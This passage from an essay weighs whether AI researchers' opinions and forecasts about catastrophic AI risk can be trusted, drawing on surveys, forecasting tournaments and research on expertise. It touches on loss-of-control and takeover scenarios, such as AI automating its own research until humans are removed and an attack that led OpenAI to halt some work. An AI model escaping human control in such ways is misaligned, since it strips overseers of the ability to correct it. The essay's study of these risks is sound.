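| 3 | 80% | Extinction |

Their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome is 5 per cent, and their mean is about 9. Fifty-eight of them give at least 5 per cent, and 38 give at least 10. All four figures match the AI Impacts results. Only 3 per cent of the group name extinction as their greatest worry, the same share as at UCL. These findings are consistent, because a person can give an extremely bad outcome a 5 or 10 per cent chance and still worry more about something else.

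The 35 in the third row may still seem strange, but people don't worry only in proportion to expected harm. They also worry more about what is close and nearly certain, and about what they feel able to influence, so someone who saw a 15 per cent chance of something like extinction might still put jobs first. Some of the 35 may think that malicious use is how the catastrophe would happen.

The AI Impacts survey contains direct evidence that real researchers answer in this way. The team asked 1,345 of its respondents how much concern eleven possible problems deserved over the next thirty years. False information came top, with 86 per cent saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals came seventh when the problems were ranked by extreme concern. So when the team asked something closer to the UCL question, it got a similar answer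 from a sample whose median estimate of the chance of disaster was 5 per cent.

Another possible explanation is that the respondents didn't really mean their probabilities. In an experiment that Grace and colleagues cite, members of the public gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times lower when they first saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning. Grace doubts that researchers who say 5 per cent mean something so tiny, because someone who meant one in a million would naturally round it to 0 or 1 per cent. She adds that people who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher figures. Her arguments reasonably support the view that researchers see a real risk, but they are weaker support for the number itself, since a person who has hardly considered the subject may say 5 per cent because it sounds small but not negligible.

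### Objections to the AI Impacts questions

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes two critics of the 2023 survey. One of them, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, complained that it focused on how much people should worry, and said he would rather see a careful analysis of the risks and policies to reduce them. In the FAQ, Grace replies that policy already depends on guesses about the future, whether or not anyone states them, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the decision-maker's own. She also calls the forecasts rough, and thinks they are often a better reason to study the problem urgently than to act on the exact figures.

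Dietterich is right that nobody could design a regulation from a median of 5 per cent, and Grace doesn't claim otherwise. A government can use the survey to decide whether a risk analysis is worth commissioning, but not to predict what the analysis will find.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He objected that the questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying how or when it would happen, or what the AI would be able to do. He also thought such vague ideas distract from urgent existing problems. Grace answered that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. She explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people have often assumed nobody who works in AI is worried, which, if true, would be a strong reason for the public to feel reassured.

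Van Erven has a point about the vagueness. Grace concedes that it isn't clear which extremely bad outcomes the respondents had in mind, and that some wrote of dangers other than extinction. Reporting the 5 per cent as a "chance of extinction" therefore overstates the result. But the question about people's inability to control AI does name a cause, if only loosely, and respondents gave slightly higher estimates for it than for the general question. The complaint about distraction is also hard to reconcile with the survey, in which the same researchers called for concern about misinformation, inequality and authoritarian control.

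### Interviews about automated AI research

Surveys of this kind reveal little about why researchers hold their views. In August and September 2025, Severin Field interviewed 25 researchers about the possibility that AI systems will take over AI research. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports that 20 of the 25 considered this possibility one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

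The worry is that an AI doing research could design an AI that is better at research, which could then design its own successor faster still. If this feedback loop speeds up until it no longer needs people, the result is what the interviewers called an intelligence explosion. Seventeen of the participants described a similar path towards it. They expected AI to become very good at programming, then to carry out parts of research projects under human direction, and finally to run whole projects alone. One professor predicted that people would then become the bottleneck and that companies would try to remove them "by all means".

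Participants often worried about dangers other than extinction. Their most common concerns were that the technology would concentrate power and that progress would speed up out of public view. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on whether companies would release models able to do AI research, half expected companies to keep the models for internal use. They commonly argued that a release would help competitors, or that a company would earn more by using its limited computing power for its own research. A start-up founder disagreed, arguing that the companies have to raise billions of dollars a year and need revenue to show investors.

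Participants disagreed about whether governments should set "red lines" that trigger a strong response if a company crosses them, but almost all favoured more transparency. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The sample is small, but this difference is a reason not to treat "AI researchers" as one group.

The sample was also far from random. Field and his co-authors invited 182 people. Of those who took part, they found 7 through papers on subjects such as self-improving AI, 8 through related workshops, and 10 through recommendations and contacts, including some contacts made at a training programme for AI safety researchers. So we cannot conclude from the interviews that 80 per cent of the field is worried about automated research, but the idea does have serious support among people who know the work. The AI Impacts survey is a better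 guide to the rest of the field. In 2023 the median respondent thought there was about an even chance that the argument for a feedback loop of this kind was broadly correct.

### Staff at the leading companies speak out

In 2015 Ng spoke for "those of us shipping AI technology", but in July 2026 many people who ship it signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that there was "a real risk" that capabilities would grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

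The statement's website lists 1,171 employees who signed it, and *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) gives a slightly higher total. The signatories include people who are clearly in touch with AI research, such as Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI; and Jan Leike, who led the gridworlds project in 2017.

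The signers asked for the means to slow down in case it becomes necessary, not for a slowdown now. The joint text gives no probability of a catastrophe, does not mention extinction, and commits none of the companies to anything. The signers' personal comments vary widely. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI now at the company Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement would help establish common knowledge of a "possible need" for coordination. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion".

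The 1,171 signatures also can't show what share of the companies' employees agree with the statement. The companies employ many thousands of people, and those who didn't sign may disagree with it, may not have seen it, or may dislike the idea of asking the US government for help. Not all the signers are researchers.

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and published a series of posts that millions of people saw. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces a post in which Coxon claimed that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Coxon insisted that this was not a marketing stunt, and that many executives and senior researchers express more fear in private than to the press. *AI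 researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Coxon also warned that the industry had not grasped the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence.

Several well-known researchers supported the warning within days. Evan Hubinger gave the estimate of more than 10 per cent within a decade, but he considered the current risks low and was describing a future without proper safeguards, according to Maxwell (2026) in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more and called it "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as quoted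 by Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Dean Ball, who works on policy as OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that a loss of control was "entirely possible" unless people act, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

These people chose to speak, so their estimates are weak evidence of what the average researcher believes. Hubinger and Nanda also work on safety, which people often take up because they are already worried. Coxon's view is more informative, because Coxon worked on making models more capable. Coxon's resignation is good evidence of sincerity, but Coxon's claim about what colleagues believe is weaker evidence, because it rests on private conversations. Chris Manning's 2023 statement that a "large, quiet majority" in AI did not share the alarm was a similar impression, so anyone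 who discounts one of these reports should discount the other. Both may be accurate, since Manning was describing the whole field and Coxon was describing the staff of two companies.

Axios reports that the attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI to halt part of its work on frontier models out of concern about its own systems. But a company's decision doesn't show how many of its researchers share its concern. OpenAI was also responding to an attack that had already happened, and people can take such an attack seriously without expecting AI to kill everyone.

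### What "not worried" can mean

In other surveys, too, researchers' answers depend heavily on the question. The first three rows below come from a review by Grace and colleagues, and the last comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

| Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 524 authors from two machine-learning conferences, 2019 | How likely is an extremely bad outcome from human-level AI? | Median 2% |
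| 327 computational linguists, 2022 | Could AI decisions plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war? | 36% agreed |
| 216 computer science professors, 2023 | How do you feel about where "we will land with AI in the end"? | 72% optimistic, 17% pessimistic |
| A panel of experts, 2026 | How likely is AI to cause an event by 2050 that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage? | Median 62% |

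A journalist could cite the professors' answers to show that researchers are calm, or the linguists' answers to show that over a third of the linguists fear a catastrophe on the scale of a nuclear war. Both reports would be accurate, but neither would show whether most researchers accept concerns about AI risk. The linguists' answers are the strongest evidence against the view that the whole field is alarmed, because 64 per cent of them did not find a catastrophe on that scale plausible.

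AI researchers' opinions would count against concern about AI risk only if most of them thought that the chance of catastrophe was negligible or that work to reduce it was pointless. Researchers can expect AI to do more good than harm, or worry more about misinformation, and still think that work on preventing catastrophe is needed.

In its strong sense, the premise was probably false even in 2016, when the median respondent gave an extremely bad outcome a 5 per cent chance and nearly half wanted more safety research. By 2023, 54 per cent also called the problem of badly specified objectives very important or among the most important in the field. The main evidence for the premise is that respondents did not generally think this problem was more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. That is a disagreement about priorities, as Hooker's was.

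These surveys also don't support the claim that most researchers think AI may well kill everyone. The people who say it may well do so mostly work at a few companies or in safety research. No published survey measures what share of those companies' researchers agree with them.

Support among AI researchers for slowing development may have grown since the big surveys. In 2023, 35 per cent of the AI Impacts respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39 per cent said that faster progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development.

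## Does skill at building AI bring skill at predicting it?

AI researchers' beliefs about the danger are good evidence only if researchers can foresee where AI is going. The out-of-touch objection assumes they can, because nobody knows AI better than the people who build it. But experience does not always make people good judges, even of things they deal with every day. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that earlier research had paid too little attention to the tasks experts were given, and that experts can be good at one kind of problem and poor at another.

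### When experience makes a good judge

Gary Klein studied people whose intuition worked, and found that commanders at a fire usually think of a single plan, which is usually good enough. Daniel Kahneman made his name by documenting errors of intuition. When he interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt sure he could tell who would do well, but results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value. The two expected to disagree when they began a joint paper, published in 2009, but ended up agreeing about most things.

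Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, give two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable signs of what will happen next, and the professional must have had the chance to learn those signs through long practice with quick and clear feedback. A commander who has attended hundreds of fires may have learnt to notice the warning that a burning building probably gives before it collapses. There is no such public warning before a share rises, because traders would already have acted on it. Confidence doesn't help to tell sound intuitions from mistaken ones, since both feel the same.

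Feedback can also teach people the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for sensing which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and did not wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and made his own predictions come true.

Shanteau reviewed studies of experts and found real expertise among astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, livestock judges and insurance analysts, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor, for example, may be very good at checking accounts and much worse at noticing fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think most professions have it. An AI researcher's skill at one part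 of the subject may therefore not extend to another.

### AI twenty years from now

The table applies these conditions to two tasks that an AI researcher might take on.

| What good judgement needs | Improving a model now | Foreseeing AI in twenty years |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable signs | Often present. Small training runs give a fair idea of how larger ones will go | Weak. The methods may change, and so may the money and laws behind them |
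| Quick feedback | Hours to months | Twenty years |
| Many similar cases | Hundreds of experiments | One history, with no past AI catastrophe to learn from |
| A clear result | A score on a test | People may still dispute whether the forecast came true |

Someone who made a twenty-year forecast every year of a forty-year career would learn the results of about half of them, starting at mid-career. Most of those forecasts would also cover overlapping periods, so one surprise could make many of them wrong at once. Nobody can become good at a task with feedback like this. Kahneman and Klein note that intelligence analysts and finance professionals get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgements, but that feedback on their long-term ones is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". They think this leads to overconfidence, because people who succeed at short-term judgements feel qualified to make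 long-term ones.

Predicting what AI will do is harder than predicting what it will be able to do. A catastrophe would depend on which systems companies release, what governments allow, how an attack might unfold and how people would respond. Training neural networks gives a researcher no practice at judging any of these.

However, the two conditions apply only to intuition. A researcher who sets out an argument or fits a trend to data doesn't need a trained instinct, and other people can check the steps. Kahneman and Klein accept that simple formulas beat human judgement when the available evidence predicts the outcome only weakly, mainly because a formula applies the same rule every time. Their work is therefore a reason to distrust a percentage based only on a researcher's intuition, whether alarming or reassuring, but not to ignore a researcher's arguments.

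No other profession has the necessary practice either. In 2021 Holden Karnofsky was one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, which had produced several long reports on when AI might transform the world. His *AI Timelines* observes that those reports drew on neuroscience to compare AI models with brains, economics to judge whether explosive growth is plausible, and history to see how earlier predictions had fared. No job or credential covers all of this, and Karnofsky concluded that the subject had no "field" of experts devoted to it. He thought relying only on AI researchers would be like asking solar panel or oil companies to forecast climate change. Such companies have some of the relevant knowledge, but forecasting is a different activity from building things.

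Several small groups now forecast AI professionally, so Karnofsky's description is a little out of date. But none of them has existed long enough to have a track record on questions that take twenty years to settle.

### Twenty-five-year forecasts in world politics

Kahneman and Klein took their main example of an unpredictable environment from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. They wrote that his 2005 study found experts no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts, and they concluded that the task is impossible. Tetlock thinks people have exaggerated how badly the experts did. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues agree that experts struggled to beat people from other fields. But the 2005 study did not show that the experts did no better than chance, and it had no evidence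 on whether forecasts more than five years ahead are futile.

Tetlock collected some longer-range forecasts that nobody could fully score until 2022. In 1988 and 1997 he asked specialists and generalists how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers and prove it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. The specialists beat the generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders.

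*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* reports how much better specialists did than generalists at forecasting which countries would get nuclear weapons. The score is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen country that later got them than to a randomly chosen country that did not. Guessing earns 0.5 and perfect ranking earns 1. On the 25-year forecasts, specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89. The specialists' lead was larger at 25 years than at 5, whereas a sceptic about long-range expertise would expect it to be smaller.

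The result may overstate everyone's skill, because the questions were fairly easy. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea crossed the nuclear threshold after 1997, and Tetlock and colleagues note that Pakistan was obviously a likelier candidate than Iceland. They also list small samples, a flawed probability scale and a rushed schedule among the study's weaknesses. Still, the study is evidence that some specialists can forecast far ahead when their subject changes slowly and has known preconditions, such as reactors and enriched uranium. A few questions about AI are like this, such as how much electricity data centres could draw by a given year. The question of whether an AI will one day escape human control is different, because there are no earlier cases to compare.

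Tetlock and colleagues also describe a skill that has nothing to do with knowing the subject. If an event has a chance f of happening in any one year, and the years are independent, its chance of happening at least once in T years is

1 − (1 − f)^T.

A 1 per cent yearly chance of nuclear war comes to a 63.4 per cent chance over a century. People who average the yearly figures will say 1 per cent, and people who add them up will say 100 per cent. A physicist who is an expert on warheads can make either mistake, and so can a machine-learning researcher who is asked about the chance of extinction by 2100.

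### Two dates for nearly the same event

Some faults in a forecast can be found long before its target date because it conflicts with another forecast. The AI Impacts surveys asked when machines would outdo people at every task and, in a separate question, at every occupation. Both questions were about what would be feasible, not what people would adopt. The table gives the year by which the combined forecast for each question reached a 50% chance.

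| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, or come very close. In 2023 respondents' answers about tasks and occupations were 69 years apart. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* suggests that they may have pictured people keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood, or may not have thought carefully about the questions. Both questions included an instruction to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, so the first explanation works only if respondents overlooked it. Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they mention that the question about occupations came after several others about particular jobs, which could have put people in a different frame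 of mind.

Smaller changes in wording also had large effects. Some respondents gave the number of years until machines would have a 50 per cent chance of doing every task, and their combined answer was 17 years. Others in the same survey gave the chance that this would happen within fixed periods, and their answers implied 34 years.

The dates are also unstable. The forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. The date for every occupation moved 28 years later and then 48 years earlier. ChatGPT appeared between the last two surveys and gave researchers good reason to change their minds, but it can hardly justify a 48-year change in when they expect surgeons, electricians and everyone else to become replaceable. Respondents also later gave more distant dates for 15 of the 18 narrower tasks in the 2016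 survey, even though they expected AI to be able to do every task sooner.

Grace and colleagues call their respondents experts in AI research, "not AI forecasting", and their results support this description. People can cite 2047 to show that researchers expect human-level AI within a generation, or 2116 to show that it is a problem for our great-grandchildren. The surveys are better evidence that researchers are very unsure than for either date.

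### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

People who build AI may not be practised forecasters, so people who are might predict it better. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI or nuclear war, and the others were "superforecasters", who had been exceptionally accurate in earlier tournaments, mainly on geopolitics. From June to October they made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. The organisers gave prizes for good written arguments. Nobody can yet check a forecast about 2100, so for dates after 2030 the organisers also rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say.

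Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the median forecasts. "Extinction" here includes a fall in the human population to below 5,000.

| Event | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% |
| AI causes extinction by 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% |
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |
| By 2100, AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 12% | 2.13% |

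The specialists' estimated probability of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. According to Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, four months of argument did not materially change either side's mind. Part of the disagreement was about whether very capable AI would arrive at all, but a gap remained when a follow-up survey asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence exists by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was then 1 per cent, and the AI specialists' was 6 per cent.

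In both groups, the people who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk, which seems to favour the lower figures. But superforecasters did better at this only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They are a small community and often discuss forecasts with one another, so their advantage is doubtful evidence that they are better at predicting the future.

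A later test compared the forecasts with what happened. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, including four about what AI could do. The table shows the probability each group had given to the level of progress AI reached.

| AI result | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
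| MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

AI specialists and superforecasters both expected much slower AI progress than there was, and the superforecasters were further off. In climate technology, the specialists were further off, because they had expected faster progress than the superforecasters did and there was little. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the specialists' median forecast had been $3.50 and the superforecasters' $4.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the specialists had forecast 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million.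 The AI specialists may have done better because they understood their technology better, or because specialists generally expect more progress in their own subject, which makes their forecasts more accurate when progress is fast.

Over all 38 questions, specialists working within their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters, and both easily beat educated members of the public. Individually, neither specialists nor superforecasters beat simple rules predicting no change or a continuation of the current trend, but such rules are hard to beat when, as here, many questions concern unlikely events or slow trends. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal.

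The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run fears to trust, but the most accurate forecasters were about as worried about extinction as the least accurate. So we can't use the superforecasters' record to confirm their estimate of 0.38 per cent, or the specialists' better forecasts of AI test results to confirm theirs of 3 per cent.

### Forecasts one year ahead

AI forecasts look much better over a single year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, scored 421 people's predictions about the state of AI at the end of 2025. About three quarters of the forecasters had some experience of AI, mostly five years or less. The group as a whole was unusually worried about AI and expected human-level AI unusually soon, so it is a poor guide to the field's opinions, but its accuracy is still interesting.

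| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
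| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts for the first two tests were almost exactly right, and only the one for hacking was badly wrong. The forecasters also expected about half as much company revenue and three times as much public concern as there turned out to be. An out-of-date starting figure explains some of the revenue error, but not most of it. They gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would change its rating from medium to high for the risk that its models could help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, which it did. These results roughly fit the idea of fractionated expertise, since people who followed AI closely were good at predicting its test scores, for which there is frequent feedback, and less good at predicting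 what would happen outside the laboratory.

Epoch AI also compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later, and found that the two groups were about equally accurate. As in the tournament, accuracy on short-run questions was not tied to a particular long-run view. The exercise had no comparison group from outside AI, so it cannot show how much the participants' experience in the field helped.

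Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has regularly surveyed more than 300 experts (computer scientists, AI company staff, economists and policy specialists), along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The public usually expects less progress than the experts, but the four kinds of expert hardly differ. Of 408 comparisons between them in the first three rounds, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20. If building AI gave people special insight into its future, computer scientists and company staff ought to disagree with economists much more than this.

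Agreement doesn't show that a forecast is accurate. In 2025 the panel's median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous open problems in mathematics, by 2040. That is about 6 per cent a year if the chance is the same every year. In November 2026 Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems. This early proof fits the tournament's finding that most people underestimated AI in mathematics, though one result doesn't refute a 60 per cent forecast.

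The panel's forecasts are also easy to misread. The institute at first reported that the average expert gave a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI does years of research in days or weeks. Readers pointed out that the institute had asked what share of the panel would say, in December 2030, that the rapid scenario came closest to what had happened. A forecaster may be certain that 23 per cent of the panel will choose that scenario, and nearly everyone else a slower one, yet think it has almost no chance of being the best match. The expected share of votes therefore doesn't give the scenario's probability, and the institute corrected its wording.

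### The revisions of 2026

The AI Futures Project has forecast AI more publicly than almost anyone. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how superhuman AI might arrive. They considered 2027 the most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that AI was progressing at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace on the measures they could quantify. They later raised this estimate to about 75 per cent.

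In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028 because of good results from new coding models (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, the project's dates hardly changed, and its forecasters felt somewhat more confident in them (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

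Three months later they abandoned those forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect that in 2027 AI will be good enough for a company to dismiss all its researchers and still do better than the best human team working without AI. Until then, even Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, had given only an even chance of it happening before 2029. The main new evidence came from METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues call an effect this large "very unexpected". They published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would change the main conclusions.

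Changing their minds so abruptly doesn't show that people don't know what they are doing, because good forecasters should sometimes make large revisions. If their probabilities are sound, they can't expect to revise them in a particular direction, because someone who expects to be more confident next year should be more confident already. Their chance of ever moving from a probability p up to a higher probability q is therefore at most p/q. For example, someone who gives an event a 25 per cent chance will later reach 75 per cent no more than one time in three. Jumps that large can be fairly common, and a forecaster who never made one would probably be ignoring evidence.

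Repeated revisions in the same direction are more suspicious, because the forecaster could have anticipated them. The project's record is mixed. The February results suggested that progress was slower than in the scenario, while the April and November results suggested that it was faster than the forecasters had thought.

The November revision does show how much the project's forecast depends on one uncertain number. METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and 1.3 would be far less dramatic. The revision also followed news that changed the forecasters' picture of the present. They study this question full time, yet in August they had not known how fast AI research was already moving at one company. Their dates for 2027 and beyond can't be more reliable than their knowledge of what is happening now.

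### Rutherford, Szilard and Simon

Dafoe and Russell's example of Rutherford and Szilard is less useful for comparing experts with outsiders than it looks, because both men were physicists. Rutherford also had a point when he dismissed atomic energy, because he was discussing the methods of 1933, which used far more energy to split atoms than they released. Szilard had the right idea but didn't know which element would make it work, and nobody discovered uranium fission until the end of 1938.

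Other experts have been too optimistic. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work that a person can do. Some years earlier he and Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within a decade, but it took about four decades. Simon knew as much about AI as anyone at the time. Experts can also be far too pessimistic, as Wilbur Wright was about powered flight, so Simon's example doesn't prove that AI experts always promise too much. Karnofsky says that excitement about AI did peak between 1956 and 1973, but that people commonly exaggerate how much hype the famous predictions of that period involved.

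Such stories prove little because people choose them for being extreme. Suppose that experts have made a thousand forecasts, of which 3 per cent were absurdly cautious and 3 per cent absurdly bold. Each side could then cite thirty striking examples, and they would be just as striking if the true rates were 1 per cent or 20. To learn how often experts are wrong, someone would have to collect all their forecasts, including the unremarkable ones that came roughly true. But Open Philanthropy notes that many old long-range forecasts are too imprecise to judge, and that others may depend on figures that nobody reliably records any more.

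### What builders do know

People who build AI have an advantage in judging what current systems can do. They know when a system that looks impressive in a demonstration fails often, whether a weakness comes from the model or from how someone has used it, and which problems their colleagues are making progress on with this year's methods. Those at the leading companies see models that nobody outside has used. If they say that agents can now run an experiment from start to finish, or still can't, an outsider has good reason to believe them.

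That knowledge loses value with time. Ng was well informed in 2015 about the limits of machine translation, but his work at Baidu could not have taught him how long those limits would last. Knowing today's obstacles may even mislead a forecaster about the distant future, because people are already working to remove the obstacles they can see.

Researchers' advantage also shrinks as questions become less about the technology itself. A researcher may know better than a general whether a model can find flaws in military software, but not what an army would do after an attack. Marcus made this complaint about the Anthropic and OpenAI staff who fear extinction, but it applies equally to researchers who find the danger absurd. Hinton's alarm and LeCun's lack of concern both rest partly on judgements about politics, institutions and human behaviour, and their achievements in neural networks don't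 make them authorities on those subjects.

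## Who ends up holding which view, and why

The out-of-touch objection is that AI researchers are unworried because of what they know, and that people who fear a catastrophe misunderstand AI. Worried people often reply that researchers stay calm to protect their careers or because they have never encountered the arguments for worrying. If either side is right about how the other came to its view, an outsider has a reason to give that view less weight.

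People in a group can also agree because they joined partly on the basis of a belief they already held, which is called a selection effect. *The Paradox of Expert Opinion* gives the example of philosophers of religion. In a survey of philosophers, 70 per cent of those specialising in religion accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with 16 per cent of all respondents. These specialists know the arguments about God better than other philosophers do, but believers are also more likely to choose the subject. The same may be true of people who specialise in the dangers of AI.

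### What a worried specialist adds

A likelihood ratio measures how far someone's opinion should move an outsider. For a worried person, it is

P(worried, if the danger is real) / P(worried, if it is not),

and the outsider multiplies the odds of danger by it. Suppose that 95 per cent of AI safety specialists would be worried whether or not the danger is real, because worry brought them into the field. The ratio for each of them is 0.95/0.95, or 1, so even a thousand worried specialists would leave the odds where they were.

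Now suppose that people with no previous opinion hear the arguments, which persuade 30 per cent of them if the danger is real and 20 per cent if it is not. Learning that one of these people was persuaded would multiply an outsider's odds of danger by 0.30/0.20, or 1.5. An outsider who began at 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9, would move to 1.5 to 9, or about 14 per cent.

Newcomers who remain unpersuaded count too. Each one lowers the odds, multiplying them by 0.70/0.80, or 0.875. If ten newcomers make up their minds separately, the results are as follows.

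| Newcomers persuaded, out of ten | Combined ratio | An outsider who began at 10% moves to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 3% |
| 2 | 0.77 | 8% |
| 3 | 1.33 | 13% |
| 5 | 3.89 | 30% |

On these figures, the newcomers' reactions are evidence of danger only if the arguments persuade more than about a quarter of them. Someone who hears only from those who were persuaded will therefore overestimate the evidence. If all ten heard the same eloquent speaker, their judgments were not independent, so multiplying their likelihood ratios would overstate the evidence, whether it points toward danger or away from it.

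The assumption that specialists would be equally worried whether or not the danger is real is a strong one, because they go on learning after they join the field and some would presumably leave if they found the danger slight. Suppose instead that 97 per cent would be worried if the danger is real and 90 per cent if it is not. The likelihood ratio for a worried specialist is then only 1.08, but for an unworried one it is 0.03/0.10, or 0.3, which is much stronger evidence against the danger than a worried specialist is for it. The same reasoning applies to people who build AI. Someone who thinks the work might kill everyone is less likely to take it up, so a builder who becomes alarmed is more informative than one who stays calm.

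*The Paradox of Expert Opinion* argues that this effect would appear even among perfectly rational people with the same values, if they happen to see different evidence and choose the field where their work looks most valuable. A reader objected that rational people who knew each other to be rational would end up agreeing. The reply was that they would agree only if they shared every belief faster than they formed new ones.

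### A survey of 59 safety leaders

In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25 per cent, the mean was 34 per cent, and the range was 5 to 95 per cent. The lowest answer was as high as the median in AI Impacts' survey of machine-learning researchers, which asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by AI.

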